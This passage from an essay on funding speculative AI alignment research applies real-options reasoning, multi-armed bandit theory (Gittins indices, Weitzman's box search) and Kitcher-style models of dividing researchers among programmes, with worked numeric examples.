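A better test is worth much more. Cutting *f* from 0.06 to 0.02 adds about 1 to the expected gain, so a funder could spend half a million dollars on independent replication, or on an outside team trying to break the main result, and still come out ahead. Drug companies have had a related problem: after inflation, they spent nearly 100 times as much per new drug in 2010 as in 1950, despite huge advances in science and technology. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) use decision theory to explain this contrast, arguing that the quality of tests can matter more than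 the quantity.

These results depend on how much success is worth, which is what funders disagree about most. If success were worth 400 instead of 200, the funder could tolerate an *f* of about 0.3. Above about 650, even committing to both stages at the start would be worthwhile. Someone who thinks a working theory of alignment would be worth thousands of times its cost therefore doesn't need option reasoning to justify funding it. Such reasoning matters most to a funder who thinks the whole programme is a bad investment but the early stage might be a good one.

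### When uncertainty helps

Uncertainty can make a project more valuable, as people who use option reasoning often argue, but only if the funder can learn something and then stop funding it.

If every programme had the same 4.9 per cent chance of success, no early result could distinguish one from another, the follow-up would always lose 20.2, and the early stage would be worthless. If one programme in ten is promising, as before, the average chance is still 4.9 per cent, but the early stage gains 3. If one in twenty is promising and a promising programme has a 79 per cent chance of success, the average is again 4.9 per cent and the gain rises to 4.4. A funder who commits to both stages loses 22.2 in all three cases, so a wider spread in the programmes' chances benefits only a funder who can stop after the early stage.

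The funder also has to learn what success would be worth before deciding on the follow-up. Suppose success is equally likely to be worth 0 or 400, so the average is still 200. If the early stage reveals which, and also shows for certain whether the programme is promising, the expected gain rises from 3 to 4.5. If the funder finds out the value only after the follow-up, the gain stays at 3. Huchzermeier and Loch (2001), in *Project Management Under Risk*, found that extra variability can reduce the value of flexibility if managers learn the outcome after making all their decisions, or if the variability makes them less likely to use their flexibility.

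Much of the uncertainty about alignment theory may last until it is too late to fund a follow-up. The theory would be worth most if ordinary experimental methods failed on much more capable systems, and funders may not find out in time whether they will. This uncertainty is a reason to give some weight to the possibility that they will fail, but it doesn't add any option value.

Whether a funder should wait depends on what it can learn without investing. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates technical uncertainty, about how much work a project will need, from uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials. Prices change whether or not anyone invests, but only doing the work reveals how much is needed.

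In one of his examples, a project pays $2.80 when finished. The first phase costs $1. There is an even chance that this finishes the job, and otherwise a second phase costs $4. The expected cost of the whole project is $3, which is more than it pays. But a firm that will stop if the second phase proves necessary has an expected gain of

0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = $0.40

Waiting would reveal nothing, so the firm should start now.

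In another example, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now gains 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gains 0.5 × $1.20 = 60 cents on average, so the firm should wait.

An alignment funder faces technical uncertainty about whether a conjecture is provable, or whether a method that works on random networks can also work on trained ones. It also faces uncertainty about the price of research labour, which AI companies may lower whatever the funder does. ARIA faced both. The prospect of cheaper skills was a reason to wait, but only the experiment ARIA cancelled could have tested the controller.

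### No market price

The value of the oil lease came from the price of oil. No traded asset rises and falls with the prospects of agent foundations, so nobody can construct a matching portfolio, and the formulas that traders use do not apply. A funder also has no price history from which to estimate how uncertain a programme's value is. This is dangerous because the method gives a programme a higher value when uncertainty is greater, so an advocate who knows very little could use that ignorance to argue for a large grant.

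But a funder can do without the pricing formulas. The two-stage example used only probabilities and expected values. A market price is useful partly because it shows how much investors want to be paid for bearing risk, but Pindyck points out that technical uncertainty is largely diversifiable. How hard a project turns out to be has little to do with the state of the economy, so an investor with many projects can mostly ignore the risk of any one. A foundation with many grants is in a similar position. The arithmetic is therefore sound, but calling it option pricing would overstate its precision, because it still relies on someone's guess that one programme in ten is promising.

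The lack of a price does more harm after the early stage. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, note that investors in shares can always see what an option is worth, and that their own behaviour doesn't affect the price. In research, the people who know most about a programme's prospects are usually the ones asking for the follow-up. Myers saw a similar problem in companies, where he thought outsiders usually can't observe an investment's value and managers would shade their estimates when it suited the shareholders. Researchers have a reason to shade theirs upwards, often without meaning to. This makes poor programmes more likely to pass, which in the example is by far the more expensive error.

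### Failure that nobody can prove

Adner and Levinthal's main objection is that it is hard to know when to stop a project. The holder of a financial option waits to see what the market does, whereas a company with a new technology acts and learns from the result. A trial can prove that the project works, but if the technology misses its target, the company has learned only that this team didn't reach this target with this much time and money. Another year or another market might bring success, so no trial can prove that the project will never work.

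The work also changes, because a failed experiment may suggest a goal that nobody had in mind when the company approved the project. Projects usually have no expiry date, and an option looks more valuable the longer people assume they can keep it open. Senior managers who oversee many projects can drop one fairly easily, but the people working on it have their careers at stake. Staff at one technology company used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

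Adner and Levinthal conclude that a company must fix a project's goals, deadline and stopping rules in advance to get option value from it. This rigidity may lead the company to discard useful discoveries. They think valuing projects as options suits well-defined investments, such as a factory abroad, better than an open-ended search for new technology.

Unfortunately, this describes speculative research well. Failing to prove a theorem in five years does not show that the theorem is false, and a theorist can always argue that the definition needs more work.

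McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that abandoning a project is only one kind of flexibility, and that the rights to change its size or direction also have value. They also object that stopping rules written at the start of a project are set when people know least about it. When a company can't stop a project, they blame its management rather than the theory. Their remedies include setting a public limit on spending, reviewing projects regularly, making failure less threatening, and having someone other than the project's initiator evaluate it.

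Their example is a team that planned to spend heavily on Bluetooth services, assuming that millions of people would own suitable devices within three years. On McGrath's advice, the team instead started with small markets where customers would pay for the existing technology. The company later folded the work into an existing business and closed the separate venture, which was easier because it had spent less. This account of how investing in stages helps is plausible, but it comes from the adviser.

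In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal answer that their critics treat a strategic choice as a detail of implementation. An organisation that stops efficiently will lose some discoveries, and good management can't prevent that loss. Two other replies in the same exchange are more hopeful. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, suggest that organisations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases, because ignoring such investments would harm them badly. Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, argues that people keep funding failing projects mainly outside unregulated, profit-making companies. Most funders of speculative alignment research are foundations and government agencies, so this argument offers them less reassurance than it may offer a company's shareholders.

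McGrath and colleagues called the use of real options in management "preparadigmatic", also citing Kuhn. Twenty years later, Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, still saw unresolved problems with the method's value and proper use.

The disagreement is narrower in practice than it looks, because a funder can end a grant on schedule and still support a new idea that came out of it. Suppose that a funder had backed singular learning theory in 2023 solely to explain why neural networks generalise. A strict stopping rule might have ended the grant before anyone used the theory to choose training data. With no rule, almost any new direction would have been a reason to continue. The funder could instead have ended the original grant on schedule and treated the new idea as a fresh application, with its own early stage and test. The funder could then pursue the discovery without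 using it to justify continuing the failed work. This approach takes some time and paperwork, and it works only if the researchers name a result in advance that would count against them. The Alignment Research Center has come close to doing this, but agent foundations researchers mostly have not.

### Results that anyone can use

McGrath and colleagues think an investment has option value only if it gives the investor special access to later opportunities. A company gets that access from a patent but not from a published theorem. Trigeorgis calls an opportunity that any competitor can take a shared option, and compares it to a public good of the whole industry. Because rivals can take part of the value, a company may have to invest earlier than it would like, or may decide not to invest.

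This objection mostly doesn't apply to a foundation that aims to make AI systems safer, because it gains just as much when somebody else uses the result. It may even save money, since a government or an AI company could pay for the follow-up, but it must still count that spending as a cost. Leaving it out would double the expected gain from 3 to 6 in the two-stage example with a perfect signal, but the extra 3 would be somebody else's money. The objection partly applies to an AI company that funds theory, since the company benefits from safer systems everywhere but also pays for work that its competitors can use.

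Shared results also create a reason to wait that doesn't arise in Pindyck's model. Funders learn about a theory's difficulty only if one of them pays for the work, but each can learn for free if another goes first. If they all wait, nobody finds out which programmes are promising. Conditional grants can help. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's conditional grant to Timaeus gave other donors a reason to fund the early stage themselves.

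## How much exploration does bandit theory recommend?

Option reasoning is a way to value one programme at a time. A funder with several programmes must also divide its money between exploitation (spending on what looks best now) and exploration (spending to learn whether something else is better). Mathematicians study this choice with the multi-armed bandit model, named after the one-armed bandit, an old nickname for the slot machine.

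In the simplest bandit problem, a gambler faces several arms. Each arm pays $1 with a fixed chance that the gambler doesn't know, and otherwise pays nothing. The gambler pulls one arm per round and sees the result. Regret is how much less the gambler's rule earns, on average, than always pulling the best arm would. Suppose two arms pay with chances 0.5 and 0.4. A gambler who alternates between them for 10,000 rounds pulls the worse arm 5,000 times and loses 10 cents each time on average, so the regret is $500. A gambler who always pulls the arm with the best average so far may lose almost twice that, because a few unlucky early pulls can make them abandon the better arm for good.

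### Three rules

An upper confidence bound rule gives each arm a score for how good it might plausibly be, and pulls the arm with the highest score. In one common version the score is

average payment so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds played and n is the number of times the gambler has pulled this arm. Suppose that after 100 rounds arm A has paid 40 times in 80 pulls, and arm B has paid 8 times in 20. A's score is 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84 and B's is 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the gambler pulls B, although it has the lower average. Each pull of B shrinks its bonus. The bonus of a neglected arm slowly grows with t, so the gambler never abandons any arm completely.

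Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses random draws instead of a bonus. The gambler keeps a probability distribution for each arm's true chance of paying, draws one number at random from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest number. Each arm's chance of being pulled therefore equals the probability that it is the best. With the same 100 results, B has about a one-in-five chance of being better than A, so the gambler pulls it about one time in five.

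Neither rule is exactly optimal. The problem had a reputation for being very difficult. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells a story in which a well-known researcher was asked how he would respond to news of a solution, and answered that it was not the kind of problem that can be solved. John Gittins and David Jones published a solution in 1974.

They compared each uncertain arm with a fixed payment that the gambler can switch to at any time and then receive in every later round. The gambler should pull the arm if the payment is very small and take the payment if it is close to $1. The arm's Gittins index is the payment at which both choices are equally good, and the optimal rule is to pull the arm with the highest index. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, finds the index by guessing a payment, working backwards from a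 distant round to see which choice is better, and adjusting the guess. An arm's index depends only on its own record, so adding more arms doesn't make the calculation harder.

### The value of patience

Gittins's theorem assumes that the rounds never end and that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar in the round after that is worth 81 cents.

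Take an arm that nobody has tried, and suppose that every chance of paying between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Its expected payment is 0.5. One success raises that to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. A simple plan is to pull the arm once, stay with it forever if it pays, and otherwise take a fixed payment z forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, all the later rounds together count for nine times as much as the first, so the plan is worth

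0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × z) = 3.5 + 4.5z

Taking the fixed payment from the start is worth 10z. The two are equal when z is about 0.64. The true index is a little higher, about 0.70, because the gambler can also change their mind later.

The index rises as the gambler becomes more patient. In this table, the value for 0.75 comes from Gittins's own figures, reproduced in *Gittens Index* (2019), and the value for 0.99 comes from *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015).

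| Discount factor | Weight of all rounds together | Index of an untried arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.87 |

The expected payment from the first pull is 0.5 in every row, so anything above 0.5 is the value of what the gambler might learn and then use. If the alternative is a certain 50 cents per round, an impatient gambler with a discount factor of 0.75 gives up on a new arm after one failure, while a gambler with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up only after three failures in a row.

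A patient gambler should sometimes even choose an arm with a worse record over one with a better record. At a discount factor of 0.99, Villar and colleagues' figures give an index of 0.673 for an arm that has paid once in three pulls and 0.650 for one that has paid five times in ten. The first arm is probably worse, but the gambler knows less about it and has a long time to benefit if it turns out to be good.

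*Lecture 16* (Singla, 2022) gives a version closer to research. A company makes a profit of 10 a year. It can give up that profit for five years to develop a cheaper process, which has an even chance of working and would raise the annual profit to 11. The company gives up 50 for an expected gain of 0.5 a year, so even without discounting, the expected gains would take a century to make up for the lost profit. With discounting, the project is worthwhile only if the annual discount factor is above about 0.99.

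### How little exploration can be enough

A gambler who cares equally about every round has a different aim, which is to keep regret low over a large number of rounds, n. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, found the least exploration that this requires. Their bound applies to any rule that keeps regret growing slowly whatever the arms' true chances are. When n is large, such a rule must pull a worse arm, on average, at least about

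ln n / D

times. D measures how quickly results from the worse arm show that it isn't as good as the best one. For arms that pay with chances 0.4 and 0.5,

D = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.0201

The gambler must therefore pull the worse arm about 457 times in 10,000 rounds, or 4.6 per cent of the time. In a million rounds, the number rises only to about 686, or 0.07 per cent. The best rules explore heavily at first, then less and less, but never stop entirely.

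A gambler who explores at a fixed rate does much worse. If the gambler chooses between the two arms at random in a tenth of all rounds, they pull the worse arm at least 50,000 times in a million rounds, on average.

The Gittins rule can stop exploring an arm forever, which the Lai and Robbins bound does not allow. The two results are consistent because the Gittins rule is for a gambler who values later rewards less, while the Lai and Robbins bound is for one who values all rewards equally. With discounting, discovering a mistake in round 5,000 is worth almost nothing now. The difference narrows as the discount factor approaches 1. Russo (2019) proved in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* that when rewards follow a bell curve, a very patient gambler's Gittins index is close to an upper confidence bound.

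### Opening boxes

In a bandit problem, every round yields a reward, but a funder trying to solve one problem may need only one success. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studied a search of this kind, in which a searcher has several closed boxes and knows the odds of the prizes in each. The searcher pays to open boxes one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps only the best prize found.

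Weitzman gave each box an index, which is the prize the searcher would need to have already for opening the box to be exactly not worth the cost. If a box costs c and holds a prize R with probability p, and is otherwise empty, the index is

z = R − c/p

The optimal rule is to open the boxes in descending order of index, and to stop when the best prize so far exceeds the index of every unopened box.

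Suppose that two boxes cost 2 each. One has a 5 per cent chance of holding 200, and the other has a 50 per cent chance of holding 60. Their indices are

200 − 2/0.05 = 160

60 − 2/0.5 = 56

The searcher should open the long shot first, although its average prize is only 10 and the other box's is 30. They will want to open it anyway, because even with 60 in hand, paying 2 for a 5 per cent chance of 200 raises the expected result from 60 to 65. Opening it first gives them a 5 per cent chance of never having to pay for the other box.

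That saving is tiny, since starting with the long shot is worth 34.6 on average and starting with the other box is worth 34.5. Opening the long shot at some point matters far more than opening it first, because the other box alone is worth 28. Advocates of long shots could easily read too much into a comparison of 160 with 56. In Weitzman's own example, which concerns two technologies for making the same product, the right order improves the result only from 55.9 to 56.3.

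The rule also applies when a cheap look comes before a costly opening, as Scully and Terenin show. The earlier two-stage example with a perfect signal has this structure. After a good signal, the $30 million follow-up has a 40 per cent chance of producing $200 million, so the index in millions is 200 − 30/0.4 = 125. Before the $2 million early stage, which one programme in ten passes, the index is the value of z for which

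0.1 × (0.4 × (200 − z) − 30) = 2

which is 75. So a funder that already has a solution worth $100 million, and would use only the better of the two, shouldn't pay for the early stage. But if someone else has paid for it and the signal is good, the funder should pay for the follow-up.

Weitzman's result depends heavily on the searcher keeping only the best prize. If they kept both prizes, the boxes would be worth 28 and 8 whatever the order. A searcher who could open only one box should choose the safer one under either rule. Alignment would fit the best-prize condition if one complete solution made all the others unnecessary, but not if safety came from many partial measures, such as better training data, monitoring and secure software, whose benefits add up.

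Weitzman listed other conditions that real research does not meet. His searcher gets nothing until the search ends, whereas AI companies already use the results of experimental alignment work. He noted that when a search can produce benefits along the way, it may be best to begin with a cheap, low-risk project that yields some benefit early. A searcher may also be able to take a box without opening it, as a company might adopt an untested safety method to save time. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, found that this option can change the order of the search and when it should stop.

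### Few rounds

A foundation that reviews its grants once a year has ten rounds in a decade. The Lai and Robbins bound is not useful for so few rounds. Even for 100 rounds, and arms with success rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the formula gives 229 pulls of the worse arm, which is more than the total number of rounds.

When the number of rounds is limited, researchers use a modified index that counts only the rounds left. Villar and colleagues give an untried arm an index of 0.86 with 80 rounds left, 0.81 with 40, and 0.56 with two. With one round left, the index is 0.50, which equals the expected payment because the gambler can no longer use anything they learn. A funder with few decisions left should therefore explore less than the classic theory recommends, and do so early.

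Villar and colleagues also simulated a clinical trial with 148 patients and two treatments whose success probabilities were 0.3 and 0.5. They recorded how many patients were cured under each rule and how often the final data met the usual statistical standard for detecting the better treatment.

| Rule | Average successes | Chance of detecting the better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal random split | 59.2 | 81% |
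| Thompson sampling | 64.9 | 80% |
| Upper confidence bound | 66.0 | 80% |
| Best average so far | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 36% |

Giving every patient the better treatment would have produced 74 successes. In a trial this short, choosing the treatment with the best average did better than two of the rules that explore deliberately, although its results varied almost twice as much. The Gittins rule produced the most successes but gave so few patients the worse treatment that the trial usually couldn't show which was better. Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet used bandit methods like these in a real trial.

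Research funders face the same conflict. A foundation that only wants good results from its own grants can drop a disappointing programme quickly. If it also wants to show governments and AI companies which programmes work, it should test the weaker ones more than the Gittins rule would.

### Late and invisible rewards

In simple bandit models, a delay in results adds a roughly constant amount to regret, because the gambler makes some choices before the first results arrive and learns normally afterwards. This hardly matters over a million rounds. But if results take five years and a funder makes one decision a year for ten years, it makes half of its decisions before seeing any results.

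Delays also favour rules with some randomness. If scores update only when results arrive, a gambler following an index rule keeps pulling the same arm until then, while one using Thompson sampling continues to spread their choices. A funder can do the equivalent by supporting several programmes while waiting for results, even if one looks slightly better.

In Weitzman's model, a delay can be very costly to a long shot. If β is the present value of a dollar received after the wait, the index becomes

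z = (βpR − c) / (1 − β + βp)

At 5 per cent interest, a one-year wait lowers the long shot's index from 160 to 79. A two-year wait lowers it to 51, so the searcher should now open the other box first if its result is immediate. Waiting has such a large effect because Weitzman's searcher can't open another box, or collect a prize they have already found, until the result arrives. A funder can run programmes at the same time, which removes much of this effect.

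A reward that nobody observes is a worse problem. The benefit of alignment theory might be an accident that doesn't happen, and no bandit rule can learn from that. The funder has to use a substitute measure, such as published theorems, benchmark scores or use by developers. The better the rule works, the more money it moves towards programmes that score well on the substitute. If the funder measures use by today's developers, it will eventually stop supporting theory meant for later systems, however valuable that theory is.

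### Linked programmes

In the standard bandit, pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. But research programmes often share assumptions. If the Alignment Research Center showed that a trained network has no compact explanation, other attempts to predict behaviour from a network's internals would also look less promising. A grant to the centre therefore buys information about several programmes, and an index calculated for the centre alone would undervalue the grant. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should start with a box whose prize is highly correlated with the prizes in other boxes, but he saw no simple rule except in elementary cases.

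Theorists now have better approximate methods. Scully and Terenin describe using an index in Bayesian optimisation, where a computer searches for the best setting of a machine or program and each test also gives information about similar settings. The index is no longer optimal there, but it performs well in practice. These methods need a numerical model of how the options are related, and nobody has one for alignment programmes.

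A set of grants can also be less varied than it looks if the programmes share assumptions. If ten programmes are independent and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent. If all ten depend on one assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 2 per cent. A funder that wants to explore should therefore consider how many different assumptions its programmes depend on, as well as how many programmes it funds.

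### Changing prospects and lost people

Gittins's theorem assumes that an arm doesn't change while nobody is pulling it, which is rarely true of research programmes. For example, ARIA's plan to train controllers lost much of its appeal as AI models improved.

In 1988 Peter Whittle began the study of "restless" bandits, whose arms change whether or not anyone pulls them. He proposed an index similar to Gittins's. It doesn't exist for every restless problem, and following it isn't always optimal when it does, but researchers have usually found it close to optimal. The general advice is to go back to neglected arms and give old results less weight. A funder that rejected provable safety in 2020 because proofs took too much human labour should reconsider it now that AI systems write them. A programme that deserved support five years ago may also have lost its purpose since then.

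An arm can change while it is neglected. If a programme loses its funding, its few specialists take other jobs, and a later grant can't simply resume the work where it stopped. So a small grant may be worth making just to keep a group together.

For a rough estimate of such a grant's value, suppose that keeping a group going costs $0.5 million a year, and that rebuilding it after it broke up would cost an extra $5 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the funder will want to expand the programme, the expected saving is $0.5 million, so the grant breaks even without counting the value of the group's research. If the chance is lower, the value of the research has to cover the rest of the cost. This argument is much stronger for a group with rare knowledge than for one whose members the funder could easily replace.

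### Why no percentage follows

The Gittins index is still useful for thinking about a grant, even though research doesn't meet the conditions that make the index optimal. For many problems with no exact solution, Scully and Terenin recommend comparing an uncertain option with a certain one of equal value. A funder can ask how good a safe alternative would have to be for the funder to choose it over a speculative programme. That threshold should be higher than the programme's expected return only if the funder will learn something in time to act on it.

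Bandit theory doesn't recommend a single share of the budget for exploration, because the share depends on the odds of success. In the Lai and Robbins formula, the worse of two arms gets 4.6 per cent of 10,000 rounds when the arms' chances of success are 0.4 and 0.5. When the chances are 0.01 and 0.02, it gets about 30 per cent, because both arms fail so often that it takes thousands of rounds to tell which is better. Speculative research has odds more like the second pair, but a funder will never see thousands of results. The funder therefore can't learn the odds by trial and error, and has to rely much more on the quality of its tests and on its initial beliefs.

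If the arms never change, the best share of time to spend exploring falls as evidence builds up, so keeping that share fixed is a mistake. In research, new ideas appear and old ones become easier to pursue, which gives a funder a reason to keep exploring at a steady rate. The right rate depends on how fast prospects change, which nobody has measured for alignment programmes.

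## How should a field divide its researchers among programmes?

Bandit theory assumes that a single gambler makes every choice. In a research field, hundreds of people choose their own work, and individually sensible choices can add up to a bad division of labour.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrated this with a story about a very important molecule. Every chemist agreed that X-ray crystallography was more likely to reveal its structure than guesswork with toy models, so every chemist used crystallography. But only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists never found the structure.

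### A hundred researchers, two programmes

Kitcher gave each method a curve showing how its chance of success rises with the number of people using it. The chance starts at zero and levels off at the highest value the method could reach with unlimited labour.

Suppose that 100 researchers can work on either of two programmes. With n people, the programmes' chances of success are

leader: 0.8 × (1 − e^(−n/30))

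rival: 0.2 × (1 − e^(−n/5))

The rival programme has a much lower ceiling, but it needs only 11 researchers to reach about nine-tenths of it, while the leading programme needs 66 to reach the same share of its own.

If everyone works on the leader, it has a 77.1 per cent chance of success. Moving 11 people to the rival lowers that to 75.9 per cent and gives the rival a 17.8 per cent chance. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one programme succeeds is

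0.759 + (1 − 0.759) × 0.178 = 0.802

No other division does better. The gain is just three percentage points because the rival's success matters only when the leader fails. The first five people on the rival provide about four-fifths of the gain, and any number from 1 to 32 is better than none. So putting some people on the rival matters much more than getting the exact number right.

Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods could not both succeed, so the rival succeeds only in cases where the leader fails. The best division then puts 16 researchers on the rival, which raises the chance of at least one success from 77 to 94 per cent. Advocates of alignment theory hope for something similar, since they expect theory to matter most if experimental methods fail. Moving researchers to theory would gain nothing if theory could succeed only where experiments also did.

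Researchers who choose for themselves may all join the same programme. If they each join the one with the higher ceiling, they all choose the leader. Kitcher also considered researchers who join whichever programme would have the better chance of success once they were working on it. The first researcher would give the leader a 2.6 per cent chance and the rival 3.6 per cent, so they join the rival. A second would raise the rival's chance to 6.6 per cent, so they join it too. All 100 researchers end up joining the rival for the same reason, even though its chance can never exceed 20 per cent.

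Kitcher's remedy was to rely on researchers' ambition. Suppose that a successful programme earns a prize, and that everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning. If all 100 researchers work on the leading programme, each has a 0.8 per cent chance of the prize, while the first to move to the rival would have a 3.6 per cent chance. People keep moving until 21 are on the rival, when nobody can gain by switching. That is almost twice the best number, but still better than none.

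### Credit for being first

Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever made it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained this rule as a way of dividing labour among programmes. He argued that it works especially well when a second success would add little to the first.

In the same example, suppose that only the first success earns a prize, and that if both programmes succeed, each is equally likely to have been first. When the rival succeeds, the leader often does too, and the rival then wins the prize only half the time. Fewer researchers therefore join the rival, and their number settles at 14, close to the best number.

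| How researchers choose | On the leader | On the rival | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the higher ceiling | 100 | 0 | 77.1% |
| Best division | 89 | 11 | 80.2% |
| Only the first success earns a prize | 86 | 14 | 80.1% |
| Every success earns a prize | 79 | 21 | 79.3% |
| By the better chance after joining, starting from nobody | 0 | 100 | 20.0% |

The priority rule works less well if safety comes from many partial measures, because a second success is valuable too. If a second success is worth as much as the first, the best number of researchers on the rival programme is 16, and the priority rule attracts slightly fewer than that.

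The rule can also fail because researchers misjudge a programme's merits. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examined several ways one programme can end up with far too many people. If researchers are biased towards a programme, each newcomer can expect less credit as it becomes crowded, which slows its growth but doesn't undo the bias.

Credit may also go to the wrong person. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's well-known proof about quantum mechanics, but few physicists noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964 and became famous for it. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, simulated how news of a discovery spreads when two people make it independently. The person with more contacts usually got the credit, which favoured long-established members of the field. A newcomer who expects this has less reason to take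 a risk on an unpopular programme.

Kitcher's model also requires that everyone can recognise a correct answer, which is often not the case in alignment theory. Nobody can reliably give credit for the right definition of agency if specialists disagree about whether it is right. Meanwhile, AI companies pay good salaries for work on current models, whether or not it wins a scientific prize.

Some programmes also achieve almost nothing until they have enough people. Suppose the rival needs 20 researchers to reach its ceiling, and its chance of success rises slowly at first, along an S-shaped curve that Kitcher also considered. One person who left the leader would have about a 0.15 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 0.8 per cent for staying, so nobody moves. If ten people moved together, each would have a 1 per cent chance. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors can solve this by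 taking their whole group with them. A funder can do the same by paying for a team, whereas ten small grants to people working alone might achieve nothing.

### Should researchers share results more slowly?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how communication affects the division of labour. His 2010 model, inspired by the history of ulcer research, builds on a simpler one from 2007 that gave the same main result.

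*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the simpler version with doctors who choose between an old drug and a new one. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random opinion. In every round, they give the drug they favour to 1,000 patients, then update their opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

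A run of bad luck can make the new drug look worse. If all the doctors see those results, they may all stop prescribing it, and then they will get no new evidence to correct the mistake. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours in a ring, some will probably keep using the new drug, and their results can eventually persuade the rest. Zollman found that well-connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse drug.

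Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found the effect only in a small range. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. It also shrank as the group grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better drug and the fully connected group found it 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

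Less communication therefore helps only when a few researchers, with little data, are comparing options that are almost equally good. Alignment theory does have few researchers and little data, but nobody knows whether its programmes are almost equally good, and a proof is much less likely to mislead than a small medical trial. The effect may also be rare in practice. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) argues that historical examples of harm from fast communication may be hard to find.

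A more robust finding is that a group needs to keep several options open for a while before it settles on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions, including stubbornness and imperfect communication, work by keeping options open. But keeping them open too long is harmful. In Zollman's model, doctors who both held extreme opinions and heard little from one another never agreed.

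Rosenstock and colleagues prefer solutions that let everyone see all the data, such as having some researchers continue with the less promising theory or requiring more evidence before anyone drops it. A funder can do this by giving a few people multi-year grants and expecting them to publish everything promptly. When there is a deadline, this is much better than slowing communication between researchers.

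Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know each programme's odds. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead simulates scientists exploring an unknown landscape. Each location is a research approach, and its height is the importance of what the approach would reveal. Scientists who followed others did worse than scientists who ignored one another. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had already taken, did far better than either group and made the followers more productive. The landscape was deliberately simple, so the result supports having some mavericks but doesn't show how many.

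### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody can draw Kitcher's curves for a real alignment programme, because nobody knows how much work it needs. For such problems, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed treating each tenfold step in the range of possible effort as equally likely to contain the amount needed. If a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, there are four steps, each with a 25 per cent chance. A tenfold step is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling of the total effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

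A programme that has used 20 researcher-years needs 20 more to gain those 7.5 points, while one that has used 5,000 needs another 5,000. The small programme therefore gains 250 times as much per researcher-year, if the two problems are equally important and equally likely to have a solution.

That condition is demanding, but the small programme would still be the better choice if its problem were 100 times less likely to be solvable. The rule doesn't apply below 10 researcher-years, where by assumption nobody can succeed, so funding one theorist for two years may achieve nothing.

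The same reasoning shows how much a lack of results should lower confidence in a programme. Suppose a programme has a 50 per cent chance of being a dead end, and is otherwise solvable with the range of difficulty above. After 20 researcher-years without success, the probability of a dead end rises to only 52 per cent, and after 1,000 it reaches 67 per cent. Many speculative alignment programmes are still so small that their failure to solve the problem is hardly evidence against them.

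### Are alignment researchers crowding towards easy problems?

John Wentworth, who works on natural latents, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are tractable, and that these are not the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his account, people who try the hard problems make little visible progress, so they leave or move to easier ones, and the field gradually fills with people who chose easier work.

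This is much like the process that put all 100 researchers on the rival in Kitcher's model. Quick early progress attracts people, and their results attract others. In alignment, however, the experimental programmes make quick early progress, so on Wentworth's view most researchers have joined the programmes with limited potential.

Defenders of experimental work can reply that tractable problems often lead to hard ones. The Alignment Research Center itself began with random networks because trained ones were too difficult. Researchers also learn from experiments when they are wrong, whereas a theorist can pursue a mistaken definition for years. And people disagree about which hard problems matter. If developers can keep making mistakes and correcting them, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso expects, experimental work may already be aimed at roughly the right problems.

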